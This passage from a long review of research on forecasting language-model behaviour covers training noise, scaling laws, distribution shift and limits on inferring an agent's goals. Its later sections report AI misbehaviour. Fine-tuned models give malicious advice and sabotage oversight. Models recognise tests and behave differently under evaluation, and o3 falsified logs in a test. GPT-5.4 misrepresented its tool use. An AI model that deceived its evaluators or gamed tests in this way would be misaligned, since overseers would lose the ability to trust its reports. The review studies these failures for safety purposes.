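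Jaca and colleagues also showed how the model carries the small difference forward. When they limited it to a medium-length window of recent tokens, the altered prompt left the window before any token changed, and the runs never diverged. They interpret their results as signs of chaos. That may be right, but any process that uses continuous scores to choose between separate tokens would also be expected to produce runs that agree for a long time and then suddenly diverge.

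Other experiments obtain a clean exponent by changing how the model generates text, so their results may not apply to ordinary use. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes one that starts with two copies of a text that differ in one token and repeatedly replaces tokens in both, using the same random numbers. The exponent is calculated from how the difference between the copies grows. A later replacement can remove the original difference. Ordinary generation never replaces a token, and in tests on three small models an inserted error always stayed in the text.

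*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) shows that text can be predictable even when the exponent is positive. In its experiments, a model with half a billion weights receives a blend of possible tokens as its next input instead of a single token. At one setting the exponent was 0.091 per step, so small differences in the internal state doubled every seven or eight steps. Yet the most probable text repeated the same seven tokens for 2,000 steps, so a forecaster could have predicted every token without being able to predict the internal state.

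### What repeatable computation leaves unpredictable

Engineers can remove most run-to-run noise if they accept slower runs or higher memory use. They can then replay a failed run exactly, which helps them diagnose the failure. To forecast a new run by the same method, they would need its exact input in advance. For an agent, that input includes file contents, command results and sometimes the timing of tool responses.

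When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, knowing the input almost exactly may not be enough to predict which one will score higher. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) took the prompt "The capital of France is" and shifted its representation inside Llama-3.1-8B until two tokens were nearly tied. They tested a fine grid of points around it, each a ten-billionth of a unit from the next. About 16% of neighbouring points gave different top-scoring tokens, and the two outcomes were mixed together across the grid. Fixing the order of addition would make this pattern repeatable but no simpler.

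Islam and colleagues created that tie on purpose, so the 16% is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. In their other tests, rounding removed most tiny changes. But Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between the top two tokens is often very small in reasoning models, and a long run gives many chances for a tie.

Repeatable output can also make a model look more predictable than it is. A user who gets the same answer 1,000 times might conclude that small changes to the request won't matter, when another answer was almost as likely. Varying the wording or looking at the probabilities would reveal the near-tie. It matters little if both answers are correct, as with "Queens, New York" and "New York City". It matters more if an agent is almost as likely to edit code as to search for the fault first, because editing first may break the program.

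## What training leaves undetermined

Chance during training affects how a network later behaves. A training recipe consists of the data, the network's design and the settings of the training program. The program usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so the same recipe with a different random seed produces a different network. Two such networks tend to do about equally well on examples like those they trained on, but they can behave differently on other kinds of examples.

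### Equal scores, different networks

A training recipe is underspecified if it could return many different networks whose expected loss is about equally low on new data from the same source as the training data. Developers usually choose a network by estimating this loss, which gives them no reason to prefer one of these networks to another, even if only some would work in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem and showed it in fields from image recognition to medical genetics in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

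Data can leave a model's predictions undetermined even when the model has only two adjustable values. D'Amour and colleagues consider a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and *D* separately. If the rate is 0.25, for example, the infectious period could be one day with a β of 1.25, or ten days with a β of 0.35. The epidemic would peak with about 2% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 36% in the second. More early case counts wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

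To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Pairs of copies also gave different labels to an average of 16% of the ordinary photographs, despite their nearly equal accuracy. A larger classifier trained on far more images varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs but more on photographs with altered contrast.

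The differences can affect how strongly a model reflects social stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the copies agreed with human judges about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But some copies linked professions to men or women much more strongly than others did. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so checking one copy for stereotypes would have revealed little about the others.

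D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the training data that every copy would pick up. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a growth they suspect is cancer, and one diagnostic network came to rely on the ink. Any network trained to get the best score on those pictures would do the same, so a tester could find the fault in one copy and expect it in the rest, whereas with an underspecified recipe the tester has to examine each copy.

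### Abilities that appear with some seeds

ResNet-50's scores on damaged photographs differed by only a few points, but in some language tasks the seed determines whether a network acquires an ability at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing badly.

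As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly, because it switches from failure to success once successes outnumber failures. If the chance of success rises from 40% to 60%, a developer who trains one model at each size may well see a failure followed by a success and conclude that the ability appears at a particular size. Different seeds could have reversed the two results. Size still matters, since no single-layer model managed the longer numbers with any seed.

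Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that had already been trained, and replaced the weights in its last layers with random ones. They then trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU, and repeated this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU they tested. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't give their answers in the required form. At 10%, some copies scored close to zero while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing with four options. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. For a model three times as large, 10% was enough for every copy to reach that level.

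This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the copies shared most of their weights at the start and the seed mainly determined whether they learned to answer in the right format, a rather shallow ability. Still, it suggests that an ability is most sensitive to the seed when the model has barely enough data or capacity to learn it.

In a third experiment, on grammar, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a cruder rule based on word order. The test used sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most three-layer models scored about 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The six-layer models were therefore harder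 to predict before training but easier to predict afterwards, when a few test sentences would show which rule a model had learned.

### Why a smooth loss can go with sudden jumps in scores

The seed is only one reason why abilities seem to appear suddenly. Loss depends on the probability the model gives to each correct token, but a benchmark usually measures something else, such as whether the whole answer is correct. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

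| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the ten-token answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the final score, which might not show up on a small test, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32 points. Someone who plotted only the final score would see an ability appear suddenly, although the model had been improving steadily. This may partly explain GPT-3's sudden success at addition. A forecaster who knows the per-token accuracy can use the formula to predict such a jump, at least if errors on different tokens are roughly independent.

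Multiple-choice tests cause a different difficulty, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced through the steps of scoring:

1. The model assigns a log probability to the text of the right answer.
2. The evaluator converts this into an ordinary probability and divides it by the total for all the options on offer, so that the options add up to 1.
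3. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice, and the model scores 1 if this is the right answer and 0 if not.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step correlated with the computing power used in training. On the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions, the correlation for the log probability was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. After the division in step 2, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the final scores were even less closely correlated with computing power.

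Predictability falls because the later steps in scoring depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model scores 1. If one of them gets the remaining 0.6, it scores 0. A bigger model can therefore do worse on a question even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. For example, the right answer's probability might rise from 0.35 to 0.4 while one wrong answer's rises from 0.3 to 0.45. Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because the average probability of wrong answers is a poor guide to whether one of them is more probable than the right answer on a particular question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately, but they found that these probabilities varied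 by several orders of magnitude among cases where the right answer had the same probability.

Some researchers concluded from such effects that sudden abilities are a mirage produced by the choice of score. The choice of score can exaggerate or create a jump, but some differences between networks are real and persist under a score that changes smoothly. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy in the addition task with the loss on the worst token of each answer, and the results still formed two clusters. The same happened with a smooth score for the MMLU copies trained on the 10% mixture, although their ordinary training loss formed a single hump. A forecaster who sees a jump in a single series of models can't tell whether it comes from the score or from a real difference between networks without looking at smoother scores and, where compute allows, more seeds.

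### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Developers would like to predict a large model's score by training a few small models and extrapolating. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier project's results on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly enough to be predicted from the loss, as researchers had hoped, on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, or they changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

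Small changes to the experiment could also change the forecast. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one collection of training text seemed better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which used different model designs and a different number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they accept that better methods may make such forecasts routine.

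Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. Earlier methods first predicted the loss from computing power and then the score from the loss, so errors in the first stage carried over into the second. Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, predict the score directly with the formula

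$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *Q* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A* and α are constants fitted separately to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, *Q* is rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero. If α were 0.2, ten times the computing power would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 65%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on one set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are good forecasts, but the conditions were favourable. All the models followed nearly the same recipe, and the benchmarks were popular ones on which models of this size make progress. The researchers also excluded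 models that scored less than five points above chance from the fit, because their results were too noisy. Developers therefore can't use the formula to predict an ability that no small model has begun to show, which is the case that matters most for safety.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate network to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and its loss on individual tokens, rather than fitting a fixed formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, and it worked on families of models it hadn't trained on. This suggests that averaging the loss over all tokens discards information a forecaster could use.

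The training data probably explains much of the disagreement. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites recent work finding that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. Lourie and colleagues' reversal on CoQA came from comparing models trained on different text. So a developer can often forecast a model's average scores quite well when only its size changes, but has much less evidence to base a forecast on when the data changes too.

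Average scores can also hide declines on individual problems. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew. Developers also train a language model further before they release it, for example to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can change scores substantially with no change in the computing power spent on the original training. A forecast based on that computing power therefore describes the model before this further training better than the one people use.

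### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

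Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they prepared correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a separate model on each set. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. All the sets of wrong answers produced misaligned models, and the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

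Fine-tuning on correct answers didn't cause misalignment, so fine-tuning on these subjects isn't always harmful. GPT-4o's safety training doesn't explain the effect either, since a version without it became misaligned to a similar degree. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a numerical reward for each. Rewarding wrong answers made these models misaligned too, so misalignment can arise without imitating the wording of someone else's answers.

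Other experiments measured how often such models misbehave. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected 1,344 answers from each of three fine-tuned models. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 16.67% and 35% across several models and subjects. Most answers were not misaligned, so a short test with the wrong questions could miss the problem. The rates also depend on the questions and on who grades the answers.

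Most of this evidence comes from data that researchers designed to be bad. Wang and colleagues found less misalignment when they used more natural data. Answers written by people produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

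Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the characters, or personas, that a model learns from the text it was originally trained on. If the model is then fine-tuned on bad medical advice, imitating a malicious character makes this advice more probable and so lowers the loss. But the model also takes on the character's other habits.

To test this, they split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. One was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Other important features related to sarcasm. This is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour, though the behaviour varied with the training set. The model trained on insecure code talked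 more about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

Later work broadly supports this explanation but also complicates it. Much of the earlier evidence came from measuring how far a model had shifted along "persona vectors", directions in its internal activity that correspond to character traits. These measurements could only show an association. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified such directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then altered them and compared the effect with that of altering random directions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play grew stronger in all the models it examined, while those for refusing requests and showing empathy grew weaker. However, most of the features that changed had no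 obvious connection with alignment.

Emergent misalignment resembles other cases of underspecification in that a model could fit bad medical advice either by becoming malicious in general or by giving bad advice only about medicine, but the outcome seems to depend fairly little on chance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrower solution by varying the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the data equally well and was better aligned in general. This evidence is limited, but the success of so many replications also suggests a small role for chance. The training led to broad misalignment quite reliably, but nobody knew beforehand that it would.

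### Predicting the effect of data before training on it

If the effect is reliable, it might be predictable from the training data. The simplest method is to read the examples, but *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither human annotators nor leading language models can make effective predictions this way. Even when the examples are plainly bad, as with insecure code, a reader has to guess how broadly the bad behavior will generalize.

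*From Data to Behavior* therefore proposes a more formal task. A forecaster receives the original model and the complete training set, and must estimate how likely the trained model is to show an unintended behaviour such as bias or compliance with unsafe requests. The forecast covers the data set as a whole, so a developer could use it to decide against training on the data but not to find which examples to remove.

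The share of bad examples in the training data poorly predicts misalignment by itself. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code, three quarters had to be insecure, and even then the effect was mild. A developer who measured the threshold for code and applied it to health advice would have allowed far too much bad data.

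A model's internal activity can reveal misalignment earlier than tests of its behavior. In the same experiment, the feature for dubious characters became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on misalignment tests. Getting this warning requires fine-tuning a model on the data first, so it isn't a forecast made before training. But a short trial run is much better than releasing a misaligned model.

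Zhang and colleagues came closer to a real forecast. They found that a model's internal activity as it read a test question, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. Misalignment spreads unevenly across questions, so this would help a tester decide where to look. Such a predictor presumably has to learn from models already fine-tuned in a similar way, and it may do worse with a new kind of data.

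These methods work best when the forecaster already knows which behaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues found their features by studying a failure that others had discovered, and they say unknown failures would be harder to find. They repeated the first part of their search by comparing the models' activity on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions. The feature for dubious characters and three for sarcasm were still among the 100 that had increased most, but they don't know whether they could have identified which of these cause harm. More encouragingly, the feature for dubious characters was also more active in a model trained to cheat at programming, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

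## Behaviour outside the training distribution

Two networks with equal test scores can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so anyone predicting their behaviour has to consider how the inputs in use will differ from those in training and testing. A distribution describes which inputs can occur and how often. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution developers trained or tested a model on and the distribution of inputs it receives in use.

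Usually some inputs become more common and others rarer. For example, a model that reads X-rays might be moved from a general hospital to a cancer clinic, or receive images from a machine that didn't exist during its training. Sometimes the inputs stay the same but the right response changes, as when doctors revise a treatment guideline.

Good test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave outside its training distribution. Developers often test a model on examples set aside from the same source as the training data, so the test has the same gaps. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a network's behaviour in those gaps depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its design and training method.

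### How far the average can move

There is a mathematical limit on how much a shift can change a model's average loss. Let *P* be the distribution of test inputs and *Q* the distribution in use. Suppose that the loss *L* for each input is the same in both and always lies between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \mathbb{E}_P[L]\big| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A \big|Q(A) - P(A)\big|$$

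TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same set of inputs *A*. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

The limit holds because the inputs that are more common in use than in testing gain a total probability equal to the distance. In the worst case, the model fails on all of them and succeeds on every input that is rarer in use, so its failure rate rises by that amount. If the distance is 0.2 and the model fails 1% of its tests, it fails at most 21% of the time in use.

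Developers can seldom apply this because they would need to know how often each input will occur in use. Long texts also rarely repeat word for word, so two collections of real requests barely overlap and the distance between them is close to 1. The bound then allows any failure rate. The distance also does not depend on how the inputs differ. If every user started adding a space to the end of each request, the distance could jump to 1 even if the model behaved exactly as before.

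A model that rarely fails in testing can still have a serious problem. Suppose a model fails whenever its input contains a certain trigger, perhaps an unusual date format, which appears in one test input per million. The chance that 100,000 random tests all miss the trigger is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. A tester who saw no failures could correctly conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on inputs like those tested is below about 3 in 100,000.

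Then a popular program starts inserting this date format into its requests, and the trigger appears in 1% of uses. The model now fails 1% of the time, over 300 times the tester's upper limit. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01, so the bound correctly limits the rise to one percentage point. But at ten million uses a day, that is 100,000 more failures a day. Before the change, a tester would have needed about three million random tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger, but a tester who suspected the date format would have needed only one test.

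### A shared root for many safety failures

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures come from distribution shift. Developers presumably wouldn't release a system that did harm during training, so if it does harm in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. Plaut's examples include networks that were worse at detecting pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals outside their training data, and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it failed to identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Plaut also includes jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training.

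Plaut doubts that training can eliminate the problem, because the world keeps changing and a system may face a situation that wasn't possible during training. Training data may also not determine the right action. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients, and one day there is a vase in the way. The training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the data would fix this case but not other unforeseen ones. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

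Langosco and colleagues showed a similar ambiguity in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over gaps and enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent was rewarded equally for reaching the coin and reaching the wall. By the end of training it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still avoiding the enemies skilfully.

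Plaut grants several exceptions. Some failures also occur in training, but developers either miss them because they are rare or notice and accept them. Several agents can cause harm together even if each would be safe alone, and many privacy problems have little to do with distribution shift.

These exceptions are hard to separate cleanly from the rule. The date-format failure was already present in the test distribution, so it counts as a rare failure that testers missed, but it did little harm until a shift made it common. Because almost any failure in use involves some difference from training, a diagnosis of distribution shift is most useful when it specifies which difference matters.

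### What an observer can infer about an agent

Someone who had watched the CoinRun agent only in training couldn't have told whether it was trying to reach the coin or the wall. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer in such cases. They study an idealised agent that acts as if it had a causal model, a set of rules for how things in its environment affect one another. The agent always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances of each decision and the results, but not the model.

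A causal model also predicts the effects of interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, overriding whatever normally determines it. Two causal models can make all the same predictions when no one intervenes and still make different predictions about an intervention.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its objective is to maximise the number of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, *Z*, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the records don't show which type anyone is. The table shows the outcomes under normal conditions, which are the same in both models, and each model's predictions for when a second drug holds *Z* at 1.

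| Patient type | Normal *Z* | Recovers normally, A / B | *Z* held at 1, first model, A / B | *Z* held at 1, second model, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| All patients | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

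Under normal conditions, B cures more patients, so the AI prefers B whichever model it has. For patients on the second drug, the AI would still choose B if it had the first model, but would choose A if it had the second model. No one can tell from records of its earlier behaviour which it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability for such situations. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative in every causal model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if one decision is best in all of those models. Ruling out one of two treatments tells the observer which one the AI will choose, but if there are three, the observer might be able to rule out a dangerous treatment without knowing which of the others the AI will choose, and that may be enough for safety.

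Whether the observer can rule out a decision depends on how common the new condition already was. The second drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose *Z* is 1 anyway, so both models must make the same predictions for them. B cures all of these patients and A cures half. The records don't show what would happen to the other 60% if *Z* were held at 1. B could therefore cure between 40% and 100% of all patients, and A between 20% and 80%.

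More generally, if the observer knows nothing else about the patient, the smallest advantage that a decision *d* can have over an alternative *d*\* when someone holds *Z* at the value *z* is

$$\Delta_{\min} = P_d(Y{=}1, Z{=}z) - P_{d^*}(Y{=}1, Z{=}z) - \big(1 - P(Z{=}z)\big)$$

*Y* = 1 means that the patient recovers, and the probabilities come from normal conditions. If the result is positive, *d* is better than *d*\* in every model, so the observer can rule out *d*\*. The result is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for B against A and 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8 for A against B, so the observer can't rule out either.

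Suppose instead that *Z* were normally 1 in 80% of patients, and that B cured three quarters of those patients and A cured a quarter. The smallest advantage of B would then be 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range.

The observer also has to know what has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure is different, no record of its past behaviour rules out any decision. Partial information helps a little. Suppose the hospital starts treating older patients, and everyone knows that *Z* is 1 in 90% of them. Among those patients, B's advantage over A must then be at least −0.55, rather than −1 without that information, but the AI could still prefer either treatment.

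Most of the assumptions make the observer's task easier. The agent must always choose the decision that is best according to its causal model, and it must be "grounded", meaning that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer must know what the agent is trying to maximise and have seen the results of every available decision.

Bellot and colleagues also relax these assumptions. If the agent's model of the training environment can be slightly wrong, by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the smallest advantage of B falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent has its own idea of recovery, which matches at least 90% of the recoveries the observer records, the smallest advantage falls to at least −0.64. If the agent's goal might be unrelated to what the observer measures, it falls to −1, and the observer can infer nothing about the next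 choice from past behaviour.

An observer can learn even less from past behaviour about whether a decision is fair by the agent's own model. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair in this sense if changing, for instance, a patient's race or sex would not change the expected result under that model. They prove that an observer can never show from past behaviour that a decision is unfair by the agent's model, or that it is even close to fair.

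The analysis seems too pessimistic in one respect. It concerns what an observer can guarantee, so a far-fetched causal model counts as much as a plausible one. Real networks have inductive biases, and a forecaster who understood them might be able to say that one model is far more probable than another. The proofs also apply only to forecasts based on behaviour, so they don't rule out telling the two medical AIs apart by examining their weights, as Christiano hopes to do.

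### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may be able to detect a distribution shift. Plaut counts the end of supervision as such a shift, since a model that only seeks its evaluators' approval may then behave differently. Running more tests helps less here than with the date-format trigger, which random tests would eventually include. If every test contains some sign that it is a test, more tests will not show how the model behaves without that sign.

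At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell tests from real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked it to classify each one. It labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from six kinds of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. It seemed to rely largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

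These figures give a lower limit on the total variation distance, because the distance is a maximum over sets of runs, and the runs that GPT-5.2 labels as tests are one such set. The distance between each kind of test and real use is at least 0.93. A model that never fails such a test could therefore fail more than nine times out of ten in use without violating the bound. The true failure rates are far lower, but the bound is too loose to show this.

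A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily act on that recognition. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) and in 0.018% of real conversations.

In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced such remarks back through the training of o3, an earlier reasoning model. During a stage that trained the model's abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests, so the habit presumably came from ordinary tasks, where reasoning about how the work will be graded helps a model get a high grade.

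Later training can make it hard to tell whether a model behaves well only because it expects someone to check. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, which gave o3 a chance to falsify a log, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% before safety training to 0.7% in the released model. Written reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may still be reasoning about oversight without writing it down.

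Researchers can test the effect more directly by changing the model's internal activity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of weakening the activity associated with evaluation awareness in that model. The model became modestly more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator, with limited effects on other tests. The unaltered model may therefore be less safe in use than in testing. But Anthropic suggests that assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case the model would also do this in real conversations.

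The 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, describe the same problem in more recent models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more written remarks about being tested than in earlier models. Its card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always express in words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

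OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about behaviour outside those tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of Astra's answers at high reasoning effort. Percentages reported for other models come from different tests and methods, so they can't be used to measure how fast the problem is growing.

### Tests built from real conversations

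Building tests from real use can make them look less like tests. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next response. A separate model then counted how often the new responses fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. The researchers used these rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates after the new model's release. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026.

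The simulated conversations closely resembled real ones. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. This doesn't prove that the distributions match, because a better detector might find differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

The researchers fixed their final forecasts for the GPT-5.4 release after the model was in use but before they looked at the results. The table compares some of these forecasts with the actual rates per 100,000 responses.

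| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its use of tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which was almost exactly right. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The method predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose to 21 times the forecast.

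Over three releases, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. For types of forbidden content whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. But the forecasts for the two earlier releases were retrospective.

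Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 would have scored about as well on average as the simulation. The simulation was closer to the truth in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. This is a modest result, but developers most need a forecast when behaviour changes, and assuming no change doesn't help them then.

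Most of the large errors occurred because the simulation software did not reproduce the tools and other conditions of real use accurately enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulation had been perfect, the change in what users asked would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. Almost every long conversation is unique, so the total variation distance between one period's conversations and the next period's must be close to 1. Yet the average rates of misbehaviour changed much less than one would expect from that distance.

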